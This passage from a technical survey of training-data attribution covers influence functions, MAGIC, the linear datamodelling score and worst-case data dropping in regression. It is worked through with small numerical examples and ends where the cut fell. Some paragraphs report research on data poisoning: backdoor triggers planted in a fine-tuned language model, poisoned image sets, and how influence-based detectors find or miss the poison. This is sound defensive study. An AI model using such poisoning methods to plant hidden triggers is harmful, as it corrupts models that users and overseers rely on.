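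Retraining once with an example and once without it measures mean influence very poorly. Suppose removing an example raises a test loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is 14 times the effect. Reducing this standard deviation to 0.005, half the effect, requires averaging 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Even perfect estimates of the average effect would correlate only weakly with results from a few runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out testing as noisy rather than broken, and they show that common methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well.

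Noise from random seeds can't fully explain the earlier failures. Bae and colleagues began their cold-start runs from the original initial parameters, and Schioppa and colleagues fixed every random choice, but agreement was still poor. When a training run magnifies small differences, removing data probably adds noise itself, so the result varies as if the seed had changed, even when the seed is fixed.

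The distributional account also gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require convexity. This justification starts from unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through each training step to find how the final parameters depend on one example's weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training converges to a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence formula, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof requires suitably shrinking learning rates and nonzero curvatures that are bounded away from zero. In a test on a small regression network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the outputs. The theorem doesn't cover models whose training stopped well before a minimum.

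### Differentiating through a training run

Unrolled differentiation is simple enough to do by hand for the five marks. Take again the two steps from θ = 8 to 7.4 and then 6.92, each a tenth of the gradient of the average loss. Let r be the estimated change in θ from removing the 11. It starts at 0, and each step updates it to

0.8r + 0.04(θ − 11).

The first part is the effect of leaving the 11 out of earlier steps, which shrinks by a fifth with each new step because the step pulls θ back towards the minimum. The second part is the direct effect of leaving the 11 out of the current step. After one step, r is 0.04 × (8 − 11) = −0.12. After two steps, it is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.04 × (7.4 − 11) = −0.24.

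Repeating the two steps without the 11, with everything else the same, gives 6.675 instead of 6.92, so the true effect is −0.245, very close to the estimate. The influence formula applied at 6.92 gives −0.82, because it does not account for how short the training was. With many more steps, r approaches −1.2, the ordinary influence estimate, and the true effect approaches −1.5.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies this idea to real networks. It computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example, for one particular run with a fixed starting point and data order. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. It then estimates the effect of removing examples by treating the output as a straight-line function of the weights and following that line from full weight to zero. This last step is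 an approximation. In the example of the marks, the derivative of −0.24 is exact and the remaining 0.005 is the error of the straight line.

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers usually evaluate such methods with the linear datamodelling score. They draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its output on a test case. They also predict each output by summing the method's estimates for the examples in the subset. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over test cases. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and a score of 0 is what chance would give. Removing many examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so the comparison is less sensitive to noise.

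The score uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the predicted effects. There are ten ways to remove two of the five marks, and in each case the sum of the two influence estimates is exactly 60% of the true change. The ranking is therefore perfect, and the score is 1.

In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC scored close to 1.0 when they removed a random 1% of the data, while competing methods often scored below 0.4. MAGIC also predicted the absolute test loss almost exactly, which the score does not measure. Its score dropped when they removed 20% of the data. They attribute the drop to curvature, since a straight line fits worse as the data weights move further from full weight.

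### How long a run the derivative can cover

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters as they learned arithmetic. Half of the training text came from the web, and the rest consisted of worked examples, primitive facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and code traces. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, and the test used 200 problems that add and then multiply.

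The method failed over the full run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative during the calculation kept all the scores finite, but the linear datamodelling scores were then only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds. With 12 subsets per seed, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

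Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues saved checkpoints of the larger model before, during and after it learned the skill, and continued training from each for 100 steps. They then repeated each stretch with random subsets of the new data removed. Across 48 subsets and eight test problems per stretch, the median score was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. A simple comparison of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero. With the smaller model, the score for 400-step stretches was −0.08, but Lee and colleagues had also changed the batch size, so length may not be the only cause.

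Even an accurate ranking of text blocks applied only to the training run it came from. Scores for the same blocks under another seed, batch size or optimiser had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 with the original scores. Patterns across whole categories did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues deleted each category in turn over a longer period of training. Without worked examples the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without primitive facts it solved 126. The category results are therefore more useful than a ranking of blocks for deciding what kinds of data to collect.

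In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of error in a related method that also follows the training run. They estimated the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step while keeping everything else the same. Earlier formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas' estimates with the results of retraining. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested for three of their models.

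| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but a high learning rate could still ruin the estimate. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with both the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. This agrees with what Schioppa and colleagues had found using a different method. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. On small image networks, its predictions had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.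 The formula is useful for flagging examples that are likely to have large errors, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the error.

The same trade-off appears in choosing training data. Predicting an example's effect further ahead captures more of that effect but adds more error. When Deng and colleagues selected examples by their predicted effect, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

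### Why TRAK can rank well with the wrong numbers

Tong and colleagues also explain why TRAK can give useful rankings despite the large error of its linear approximation. In their theory, an example's influence is of order B²/n on a copy of itself but only B/n on an unrelated test point, where n is the number of training examples and B measures the size of the true parameters. The error in each case is of the same order as the influence, so TRAK can still distinguish the two cases when B is large.

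Their simulation with 200 parameters shows the same thing. For the influence of an example on itself, the linear approximation raised the 5th percentile from 0.11 to 0.18 and the 95th from 0.61 to 1.09. For unrelated points, it raised the 95th percentile from 0.07 to 0.12. These figures were 60% to 80% too high, but related and unrelated examples remained well separated.

The theory also implies that, to preserve this separation, TRAK should compress the gradients to no fewer than a number of dimensions much larger than d/B², where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters and B = 100, that means far more than 100 dimensions. Nobody knows B for a real network. Tong and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour on small photographs, although these may not fit their assumptions.

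### Choosing what to measure

An accurate method can still measure the wrong thing if the chosen output poorly reflects the behaviour of interest. Li and colleagues argue that an influence score is meaningful only if one specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process that follows. Most studies use the loss on a test case as the behaviour, largely out of habit.

Li and colleagues tested this choice by giving 20% of 45,000 training photographs wrong labels and using several methods to find them. They graded each method's ranking by its average precision, which is 0.20 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients at several checkpoints, scored 0.35 when it tracked the loss on correctly labelled images and 0.60 when it tracked the network's raw output for the correct class. Retraining without the 10% of examples it ranked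 as most harmful raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when it tracked the loss and 3.2 when it tracked the raw output. For an influence function with an approximate inverse Hessian, switching from the loss to the raw output lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.42.

The differences were larger with Qwen3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Methods that tracked the model's preference for an answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, but the same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when they tracked the loss on the explanation. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where one gradient method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the preference for an answer.

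In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They then removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest, this time using the raw output for the target answer, and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. This drop is good evidence that TracIn found the cause in this case.

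### Do the flagged examples contain the right thing?

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence estimates against text whose role they had established by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same text without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and examined the training sentences that the estimates ranked highest. To isolate the pattern, they subtracted each sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the test case from its influence on the correct version.

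For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" to 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", and was about half for the other two patterns. These figures use the best method for each pattern. An ordinary keyword search found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time. K-FAC was the best of the three approximations on all four patterns, and a method with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest.

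Facts were harder. For the model trained on general text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part.

These percentages are not error rates. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself", and a sentence about Warsaw alone may make the model more likely to produce that name. Sindlinger and colleagues could not tell such indirect support from a mistaken ranking, because they retrained without the sentences they had selected themselves, not without the ones the estimates had flagged. They also used only one random seed, which matters because the rankings of Lee and colleagues carried over little between seeds.

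### What a high score on random subsets establishes

A high linear datamodelling score is evidence that a method correctly orders typical subsets of the size tested, for the kinds of test case and training procedure the researchers used. MAGIC's score at 1% does not carry over to 20%, and a score on one fixed run does not carry over to a new seed. The score is a rank correlation, so it does not measure whether predicted and actual changes match in absolute terms, which matters if the user needs the size of an effect.

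Random testing can support a statement about how often large errors occur. If a method predicts the effect of removing each of 48 random subsets to within a chosen tolerance, its user can be 95% confident that it would miss that tolerance on no more than about 6% of all subsets of that size. That is a strong result for someone who will remove data more or less at random. But an adversary needs only one failure, and 6% of the 1.05 billion subsets of four in a dataset of 400 examples could include about 63 million.

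## Why an accurate estimate does not certify robustness

Influence estimates can be nearly right for almost every example in a dataset and guarantee nothing about the worst case, for four reasons. The calculation gives no bound on its own error. An error that is negligible for one example can be large for a group. A search that relies on the estimates can miss the sets whose effects they understate. And the estimates cover only examples already in the data, while an attacker can add new ones.

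### Six points and a line

A small regression shows how large the errors can be. The data are two points at (3, 3) and four at (1, −1). The model is a line through the origin, y = θx, and the question is whether the slope θ is positive. Least squares sets θ to the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², which is 14/22, or about 0.636. Removing the two points at (3, 3) changes θ to −4/4, or −1, which reverses the conclusion.

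The influence function estimates how far the slope falls when one point is removed. For a high point, the estimate is x times the residual (the gap between the point and the line), divided by the sum of x², which gives 3 × 1.091/22 = 0.149. The exact fall is 0.252. The table shows the slope each method predicts.

| Slope after removal | One point at (3, 3) | Both points at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.488 | 0.339 |
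| Adding exact single effects | 0.385 | 0.133 |
| Refitting the line | 0.385 | −1 |

Neither estimate predicts the change of sign. The second, which equals the rescaled influence function's estimate here, fails to predict it even though it is exact for each point separately.

### What the formula leaves out

Konrad and Kuschnig give an exact formula for this kind of regression. Removing a set of points lowers the slope by

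(sum of x × residual over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points).

The influence function has the same numerator but divides by the sum of x² over all the points. For the two high points, the numerator is 6.545. Dividing by the full sum of 22 gives the estimated fall of 0.298, and dividing by the 4 that remains without those points gives the true fall of 1.636. The estimate is too small because the high points supply most of the curvature and the influence function doesn't remove it, as with the mark of 11.

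*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes the exact effect of removing points from a linear regression as an infinite series whose first term is the influence estimate. For the two high points, each further term is 18/22 of the one before. Adding the second term lowers the predicted slope to 0.095, which still has the wrong sign, and adding the third lowers it to −0.104.

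For linear regression, an analyst can compute the exact effect of any given set of training points. In other models, the curvature can also change as the parameters move, and Zhao warns that the linear approximation can fail when retraining would move them far. The theorem of Giordano and colleagues bounds the error only by using additional constants that the influence score does not include.

An influence estimate can be zero when the effect of removing points is large. Suppose the quantity of interest is the total loss on all six points. The slope of 0.636 minimises this loss, so the gradient of the loss is zero there and every influence estimate is zero. Removing the two high points and refitting raises the loss on the original six from 13.1 to 72. Hu and colleagues point out the same problem when the quantity of interest is the distance the parameters move.

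### Joint influence and masking

The influence estimate of the slope is off by 0.10 when one high point is removed and by 1.34, 13 times as much, when both are. Either high point can keep the slope high without the other, so removing the first lowers the slope by only 0.252. Removing the second as well lowers it by another 1.385.

Konrad and Kuschnig use the term joint influence when a group of examples has a large effect together, even though each has little effect alone. Joint influence causes masking, in which an example looks unimportant because its effect appears only after others are removed. For instance, when the data contain two similar high points, each masks the other, so removing only one changes little.

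Hu and colleagues calculate how strong this can be. If a regression contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Each high point has a leverage of 9/22, so removing both has 6.5 times the effect of removing one. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. No fixed safety margin on the single effects can therefore cover every group, and the same should hold for clusters of examples that are merely similar.

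The effects of training points can also cancel. In another example by Hu and colleagues, a regression with an intercept, the two points with the largest individual effects change a prediction less together than one of them does alone. Hu and colleagues therefore question the linear datamodelling score as a measure of quality. The score assumes that individual effects add up, so a method might do well on it by fitting that assumption rather than by describing the data better.

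### Searching with the scores

So far, the set of data points to remove has been known in advance. An analyst who wants to know the worst case first has to find the set whose removal changes the result most. The best-known method that uses influence functions for this is the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP) of Broderick and colleagues.

Computing the AMIP requires fitting the model once and sorting the observations by influence score. The analyst computes each observation's score for the quantity of interest, such as a coefficient or an endpoint of its confidence interval, then adds up the scores of the k observations whose removal would, by these scores, most undermine the conclusion. The sum is the AMIP, an estimate of the worst-case effect of removing k observations. Finally, the analyst removes those k observations and refits the model once.

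For the six points with k = 2, the AMIP is 0.298, so the predicted slope is 0.339 and the conclusion appears safe. But refitting without the two observations with the largest scores gives a slope of −1. This pair is a valid witness even though the scores badly underestimated its effect. If the refit had left the slope positive, the analyst would have learned only that removing this particular pair does not reverse the sign.

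In the Mexican microcredit trial, access to microcredit lowered household business profit by an estimated $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household out of about 16,500 changes the sign of this estimate. That household's influence score was 4.95, which predicts an effect of +$0.40 without it, and refitting the model gave +$0.4.

The original estimate was not statistically significant, so its sign was never well established. More seriously, removing 15 households produced a significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. Anyone who read the original study as evidence against a benefit would have been relying on fewer than one household in a thousand. Konrad and Kuschnig later examined this trial and six others on microcredit. Removing a single observation reversed the sign in two of the seven trials, and removing 15 was enough to reverse it in all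 of them.

Large samples do not solve the problem. Broderick and colleagues show that the AMIP is the product of two quantities, the noise and the shape. The noise is roughly the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the sample size. The shape depends mostly on the share of the data removed, and is about 0.027 when that share is 1% and the scores are normally distributed. In that case, removing the most influential 1% is predicted to eliminate any effect smaller than 0.027 times the noise, however large N is. Statistical significance requires only that the effect exceed 1.96/√N times the noise, which is a lower threshold once N passes about 5,400. Beyond that size, a result can be highly significant and still depend on 1% of the observations.

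The same analysis proves an upper bound on the AMIP, but this does not certify robustness, because the true change can exceed the bound. When the share of data removed is α, the shape can never exceed √(α(1 − α)), which limits the AMIP. For the six points the bound is 0.298, exactly the AMIP's value, while the true change is 1.636. Likewise, when Broderick and colleagues describe some published results as robust to removing 5% or even 10% of the data, they mean that the AMIP was too small to overturn those results. They have not shown that no set of that size would overturn them.

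### When the refit fails too

If we add five more points to the example, the refit misses a possible sign change. Suppose the data are two points at (3, 3), eight at (1, −1) and one at (1, 7). The slope is 17/27, or 0.630. The point at (1, 7) has the largest influence score, 0.236, and each point at (3, 3) has a score of 0.123. With k = 2, the AMIP removes the point at (1, 7) and one point at (3, 3), and the refitted slope is 1/17, or 0.059. This is still positive, so the check finds no sign change, even though removing both points at (3, 3) would give a slope of −1/9.

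*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* looks for such failures in data that could plausibly arise without an adversary. In each test, removing some set of at most about 1% of the observations could change the sign of a regression coefficient. A method passed if refitting without the set it proposed changed the sign. The table compares the AMIP with two alternatives. One adds up the exact effects of removing each observation alone, instead of influence scores. The other is a greedy search, which removes the observation with the largest exact effect, refits, recalculates all the effects and repeats.

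| Data | Observations | Enough to change the sign | Coefficient before and after | AMIP | Exact single effects | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1,001 | 1 | about 1 → about −1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Small distant cluster | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52 → −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Main group with little spread in x | 1,010 | 10 | 7.40 → −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
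| Activity of two mouse genes | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536 → −0.003 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| House prices and pool area | 340 | 3 | 207.78 → −6.66 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sparrow measurements | about 130 | 1 | −0.69 → 0.399 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the first test, a thousand points follow a downward slope near the origin, and one outlier lies at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The outlier pulls the fitted line almost exactly through itself, so its residual is close to zero. An influence score is a residual multiplied by a term related to leverage, and the paper proves that both factors shrink as such a point moves further away. The AMIP therefore picks an ordinary point. The paper recommends drawing a scatter plot, which would have revealed the outlier at once.

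Calculating the exact effect of removing each point alone is enough to handle a lone outlier but not a cluster. In the second test, the ten distant points mask one another, and both additive methods select a mix of distant and ordinary points. Removing that mix leaves enough of the cluster to keep the slope positive.

### Greedy search

Greedy search handles masking by recalculating the effects of the remaining observations after each removal. In the six-point example, removing one high point multiplies the apparent effect of the other by 5.5, so the next step is sure to find it. Greedy search is slower than the AMIP because it refits the model for every observation removed. On simulated data with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, the AMIP took 0.03 seconds and the greedy search took about 75 seconds.

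The tests also favoured the method in two ways. Any set within the limit of about 1% counted as a success, so the search did not have to find the smallest or most damaging one. In the three real datasets, the researchers knew that a sign-changing set existed because at least one of their methods had found it, so datasets where every method missed such a set could not appear as failures.

Greedy search can still fail because it never reverses a choice. With the eleven points above, removing the point at (1, 7) lowers the slope to 0.385, while removing a high point lowers it only to 0.444. The search therefore removes (1, 7) first. Its best next step is to remove a high point, which leaves the slope at 0.059. The pair whose removal would change the slope's sign doesn't include (1, 7), the most influential single point, so a greedy search for two points cannot find it.

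Hu and colleagues prove that this happens for a family of regressions with clusters of copies. They also prove that greedy search finds the worst pair in one setting where two effects cancel, provided that the worst pair contains the most influential single example. In experiments on the strength of concrete, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, greedy search found sets with larger effects, on average, than a single pass did. The experiments compared the two searches only with each other, so they don't show how far either was from the worst case.

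For regressions with one coefficient of interest, Konrad and Kuschnig's exact method finds the set of a given size whose removal lowers the slope most. It scores each point by x × residual + ηx², where η is the largest fall in the slope found so far and the second term accounts for the curvature lost when the point is removed. With the eleven points, η starts at 0 and the method selects the point at (1, 7) and one high point, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.571. With η = 0.571, the point at (1, 7) scores 6.94 and each high point scores 8.47, so the method selects the two high points instead, and removing them lowers the slope by 0.741. The next round selects the same pair, and Konrad and Kuschnig prove that when a set is selected twice in a row, no other set of that size lowers the slope more.

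They used the method to check greedy search on data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia. When the aim was to lower the estimated effect, greedy search missed one switch of this kind and kept finding worse sets as the set size grew. In most other cases it came close to the largest possible change, though often with a different set of observations.

The exact method is fast, taking under 0.2 seconds to find the worst 100,000 of a million observations. But it adjusts the data for other variables only once, at the start, and does not readjust after removing observations. It also requires the effect to be a ratio of two sums, which is not true of most models. Researchers have used other methods to prove lower bounds on the minimum number of removals for regressions with several coefficients.

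### Examples that are not in the data yet

Knowing the exact effect of every possible removal does not tell us what a replacement can do. Removing any one of the original six points leaves a slope between 0.385 and 0.714, so the slope stays positive after any single removal. Suppose an attacker instead replaces one of the points at (1, −1) with a point at (10, −10). The sum of x × y becomes −85 and the sum of x² becomes 121, so the slope becomes negative, at −0.70.

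The influence scores cover only the six original points, not (10, −10). The formula can be evaluated at a hypothetical new point, but there are infinitely many candidates, and the approximation may be poor for the extreme ones an attacker would choose. For this replacement, the formula predicts a slope of −6.7. The estimate now errs in the opposite direction because it omits the curvature that the new point adds.

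Broderick and colleagues state this limit explicitly, distinguishing the AMIP, which measures sensitivity to dropping part of the data at hand, from older measures of robustness to arbitrary corruption. Researchers have also tried to bound how much influence scores can change when the data changes, which is different from bounding how much predictions can change.

### Finding poison that is already there

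Once an attacker has inserted examples, they do have influence scores, and a defender may hope to use the scores to find them, but joint influence makes this hard. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned a set of small photographs so that a network misclassified a chosen test image. When they retrained the network with up to half of the training data removed at random, the attack was no weaker, because the remaining poison was enough. The leave-one-out effect of each poisoned image was therefore close to zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would have been useless for detection. They instead averaged each example's effect over many subsets of different sizes, including some small enough for a single poisoned image to make a difference.

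Later tests with better approximations gave mixed results. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tried three kinds of attack on two collections of 50,000 photographs, with between 0.25% and 1% of the images poisoned. The defender knew one test image that the attack had affected and ranked the training images by their EK-FAC influence on it. Depending on the attack, the defender found between 17% and 100% of the poisoned images, but only 0.4% to 3.2% of the flagged images were poisoned. In one case, the defender found all 500 poisoned images but flagged about 17,000 images in total. In another, the flagged images contained a smaller share of poison than a random sample would have. After the flagged images were removed and the network was retrained, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in three of the six cases.

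Their own method measures how the scores change when the defender gives the affected test image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. The scores of poisoned images tend to drop sharply, while those of clean images show no consistent pattern. Using this difference raised the share of poison among flagged images to between 2% and 37%, and retraining then brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases.

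In one of those successes, the detector found only 19% of the poison. Removing the flagged images ended the attack, while removing the other 81% of the poison left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned images did the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the flagged set also contained well over 2,000 harmless images, but it suggests that influence scores can identify the poison responsible for an attack. The researchers carried out all of these attacks themselves, and their tests do not rule out that an attacker who knows how the detector works could design poison with unremarkable scores.

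### What random checks prove

Random retraining doesn't use influence estimates. An analyst draws a random set of k examples, retrains without it, records whether the conclusion still holds, and repeats. This works for any model, convex or not. If 1% or more of all sets of size k overturned the conclusion, the chance that none of 300 random sets would overturn it would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If none of the 300 does, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all sets of size k would overturn the conclusion.

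But randomly drawn sets are seldom the ones that matter in the worst case. In the Mexican trial, a random set of 15 households has less than one chance in a thousand of including the one household whose removal flips the sign of the estimate. With 300 such draws, there is a 76% chance that this household is never removed.

More draws do not solve the problem. A dataset of 400 examples contains 1.05 billion sets of four. If only one of those sets overturned the conclusion, random sampling would need about 3.1 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding it, roughly three times the work of checking every set once.

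## Certificates for linear regression

In linear regression, the effect of removing any set of observations has an exact formula. A bound on this formula can cover every set at once, which avoids the infeasible task of checking a billion sets one at a time.

For a line through the origin, y = θx, call x × residual the score of a point and x² its curvature. Least squares picks the slope at which the scores sum to zero. Once some points are gone, the remaining scores sum to minus the removed score. Lowering the slope by δ raises each remaining score by δx², so the scores balance again when

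fall in slope = removed score / remaining curvature.

This is Konrad and Kuschnig's formula from the previous section. The only difference in the influence estimate is that its denominator keeps the original curvature.

### A bound from two sorted lists

A simple certificate maximizes the numerator and minimizes the denominator separately. It divides the sum of the k largest scores by the total curvature minus the k largest curvatures. If this denominator is positive, removing any k points lowers the slope by at most this ratio.

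Suppose the data are (6, 6), (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 0). Both the sum of x × y and the sum of x² are 39, so the slope is 1.

| Point removed | Score | Curvature | Influence estimate of the fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Either (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −0.026 | −0.026 |

Removing a single point lowers the slope by at most 0.053, and the influence estimate is almost right. The certificate allows a fall of 2/(39 − 36) = 0.667, a valid bound but nearly 13 times too wide. It combines the score of (1, 3) with the curvature of (6, 6), although only one of the two points can be removed. The bound still proves that the slope stays positive after any single removal.

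With two removals, the certificate bounds the fall at 2/(39 − 37) = 1. This bound is exact, because removing (6, 6) and (1, 3) leaves a flat line. The influence estimate for that pair is still 0.051.

In the six-point example of the previous section, the two points at (3, 3) have both the largest scores and the largest curvatures, so the bound is exact for one removal (3.273/13 = 0.252) and for two (6.545/4 = 1.636). The slope was 0.636, and a single removal can lower it by at most 0.252, which is too little to reverse its sign. Removing both points at (3, 3) lowers it by 1.636 and does reverse the sign, so the minimum removal count is 2.

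### The exact worst case for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig's exact algorithm avoids the mismatch by ranking points in a single list by score + η × curvature. In the previous section's example, it corrected its first choice. Its last step also proves that no better set exists.

Let C be the total curvature, and suppose that the k largest values on the list add up to no more than ηC. Then every set of k points satisfies

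removed score + η × removed curvature ≤ ηC.

Moving the curvature terms to the right-hand side gives removed score ≤ η × remaining curvature, so the slope falls by at most η. For the four points and one removal, η is 2/38, or about 0.053. The largest value on the list is 2.053, for (1, 3), and ηC is also 2.053, so no single removal can lower the slope by more than 0.053.

Konrad and Kuschnig took this method of replacing a ratio with repeated sorting from a 1967 paper by Werner Dinkelbach. They checked it against an exhaustive search on simulated datasets of up to 50 observations, removing up to three, and the results always matched. In speed tests on much larger datasets, the algorithm usually finished in three rounds and never took more than six.

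If only the slope's sign matters, it is enough to sort the points by x × y. The slope has the same sign as the sum of these products, so it stays positive as long as the sum does. The four points contribute 36, 3, 0 and 0. Removing the largest contribution leaves 3, and removing the two largest leaves 0.

Published regressions usually have more than one variable. An economist may want the effect of a treatment with other variables, called controls, held constant, such as age and income. The analyst can reduce such a regression to one variable by residualising, which means predicting both the treatment and the outcome from the controls and subtracting those predictions. A line through the origin fitted to the residuals has a slope equal to the treatment coefficient in the full regression.

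However, the algorithm does not redo this step after a removal, so its answer is exact only if the residualised values are held fixed. Suppose two treated patients score 2 and 6 and two untreated patients score 1 and 3, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2. The only control is the overall average. Removing the 6 with the residualised values held fixed lowers the estimate to 0.67. Redoing the whole analysis without the 6 gives an estimate of zero, because both groups then average 2.

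The four-patient example exaggerates the problem, because removing a few patients from a large trial barely changes the averages. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that, as the dataset grows and the number of removals stays fixed, the largest effect approaches what it would be if the controls were known perfectly, provided the estimated controls are accurate enough. For both calculations to select the same set of observations, the set with the largest effect must also be clearly separated from the set with the second-largest.

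Some designs allow an exact answer with full refitting. If the effect is a difference between two averages, the worst set consists of the highest treated outcomes and the lowest untreated ones, so the only unknown is how many come from each group. Freund and Hopkins solved all seven microcredit trials exactly, giving the first lower bounds for them. They also have a fast exact method for difference-in-differences studies, which compare how two groups change over time.

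Holding the analysis fixed also makes added data easier to handle. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) considers an attacker who adds up to k records from a finite list of candidates. If the preprocessing and fitted models don't change, each candidate shifts the estimate by a known amount, and sorting the candidates gives the exact worst case, even when each source of records has its own limit. For example, the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 have an average of 5, so adding a 20 raises the average by (20 − 5)/6 = 2.5.

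### Why the general problem is hard

The sorting argument no longer works when the analyst refits the controls after each removal. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that finding the exact minimum removal count must, in the worst case, take time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to d, where n is the number of observations and d the number of variables. Their proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

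They show that a fast method would also find the largest number of equations in a list that can hold at once, which is another problem known to be hard. For example, at most two of the equations λ = 1, λ = 1 and λ = 2 can hold at once. Each equation has the form vλ = c and becomes an observation with features c and v and outcome c. The coefficients 1 and 0 fit every observation perfectly, so the first coefficient is 1.

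That coefficient can be zero only if some λ satisfies vλ = c for every remaining observation. In this example, removing the third observation is enough. In general, the smallest such removal leaves the largest set of equations that a single λ can satisfy, so finding the smallest removal is equivalent to finding that set.

Moitra and Rohatgi allow fractions of an observation to be removed. This can only lower the minimum number of removals needed to change the coefficient's sign, so their lower bounds also hold when observations must be removed whole. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* points out that the hardness of finding this minimum also applies to deciding whether removing some set of at most a given size changes the sign, since answers for every size would reveal the minimum.

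The result still allows proofs when there are few variables. If the analyst guesses the coefficients of the controls, finding the most data one can keep while the treatment coefficient is zero becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The analyst then searches over values of d − 1 coefficients instead of sets of observations. Trying many guesses gives an upper bound on the minimum removal count. Dividing the space of guesses into regions and bounding each one with a linear program gives a lower bound.

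Moitra and Rohatgi tested this on house prices in 506 districts of Boston. In one regression that controlled for the number of rooms and access to highways, zoning for large plots had a modest positive effect on prices. Removing about 8% of the districts cancelled this effect, and they proved a lower bound of 23 districts, or 4.5%, on the number that must be removed to cancel it.

With the crime rate as the only control, their bounds were 8% and 27%, while greedy search removed 90% of the data before the effect disappeared. Of the districts, 73% had no large-plot zoning, and the rest had very little crime. In 116 of 156 regressions with two variables each, the upper bound was at most twice the lower bound.

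Freund and Hopkins later used commercial optimisation software to narrow the gap to less than 1% in 94% of these regressions. But the software could not prove any useful lower bound for a simulated dataset with just four variables, 1,000 observations and a strong trend. Using another method, based on eigenvalues, they proved that reversing the trend would require removing at least 10% of the data. That method did not improve the bounds on any real dataset they studied.

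### How ACRE works

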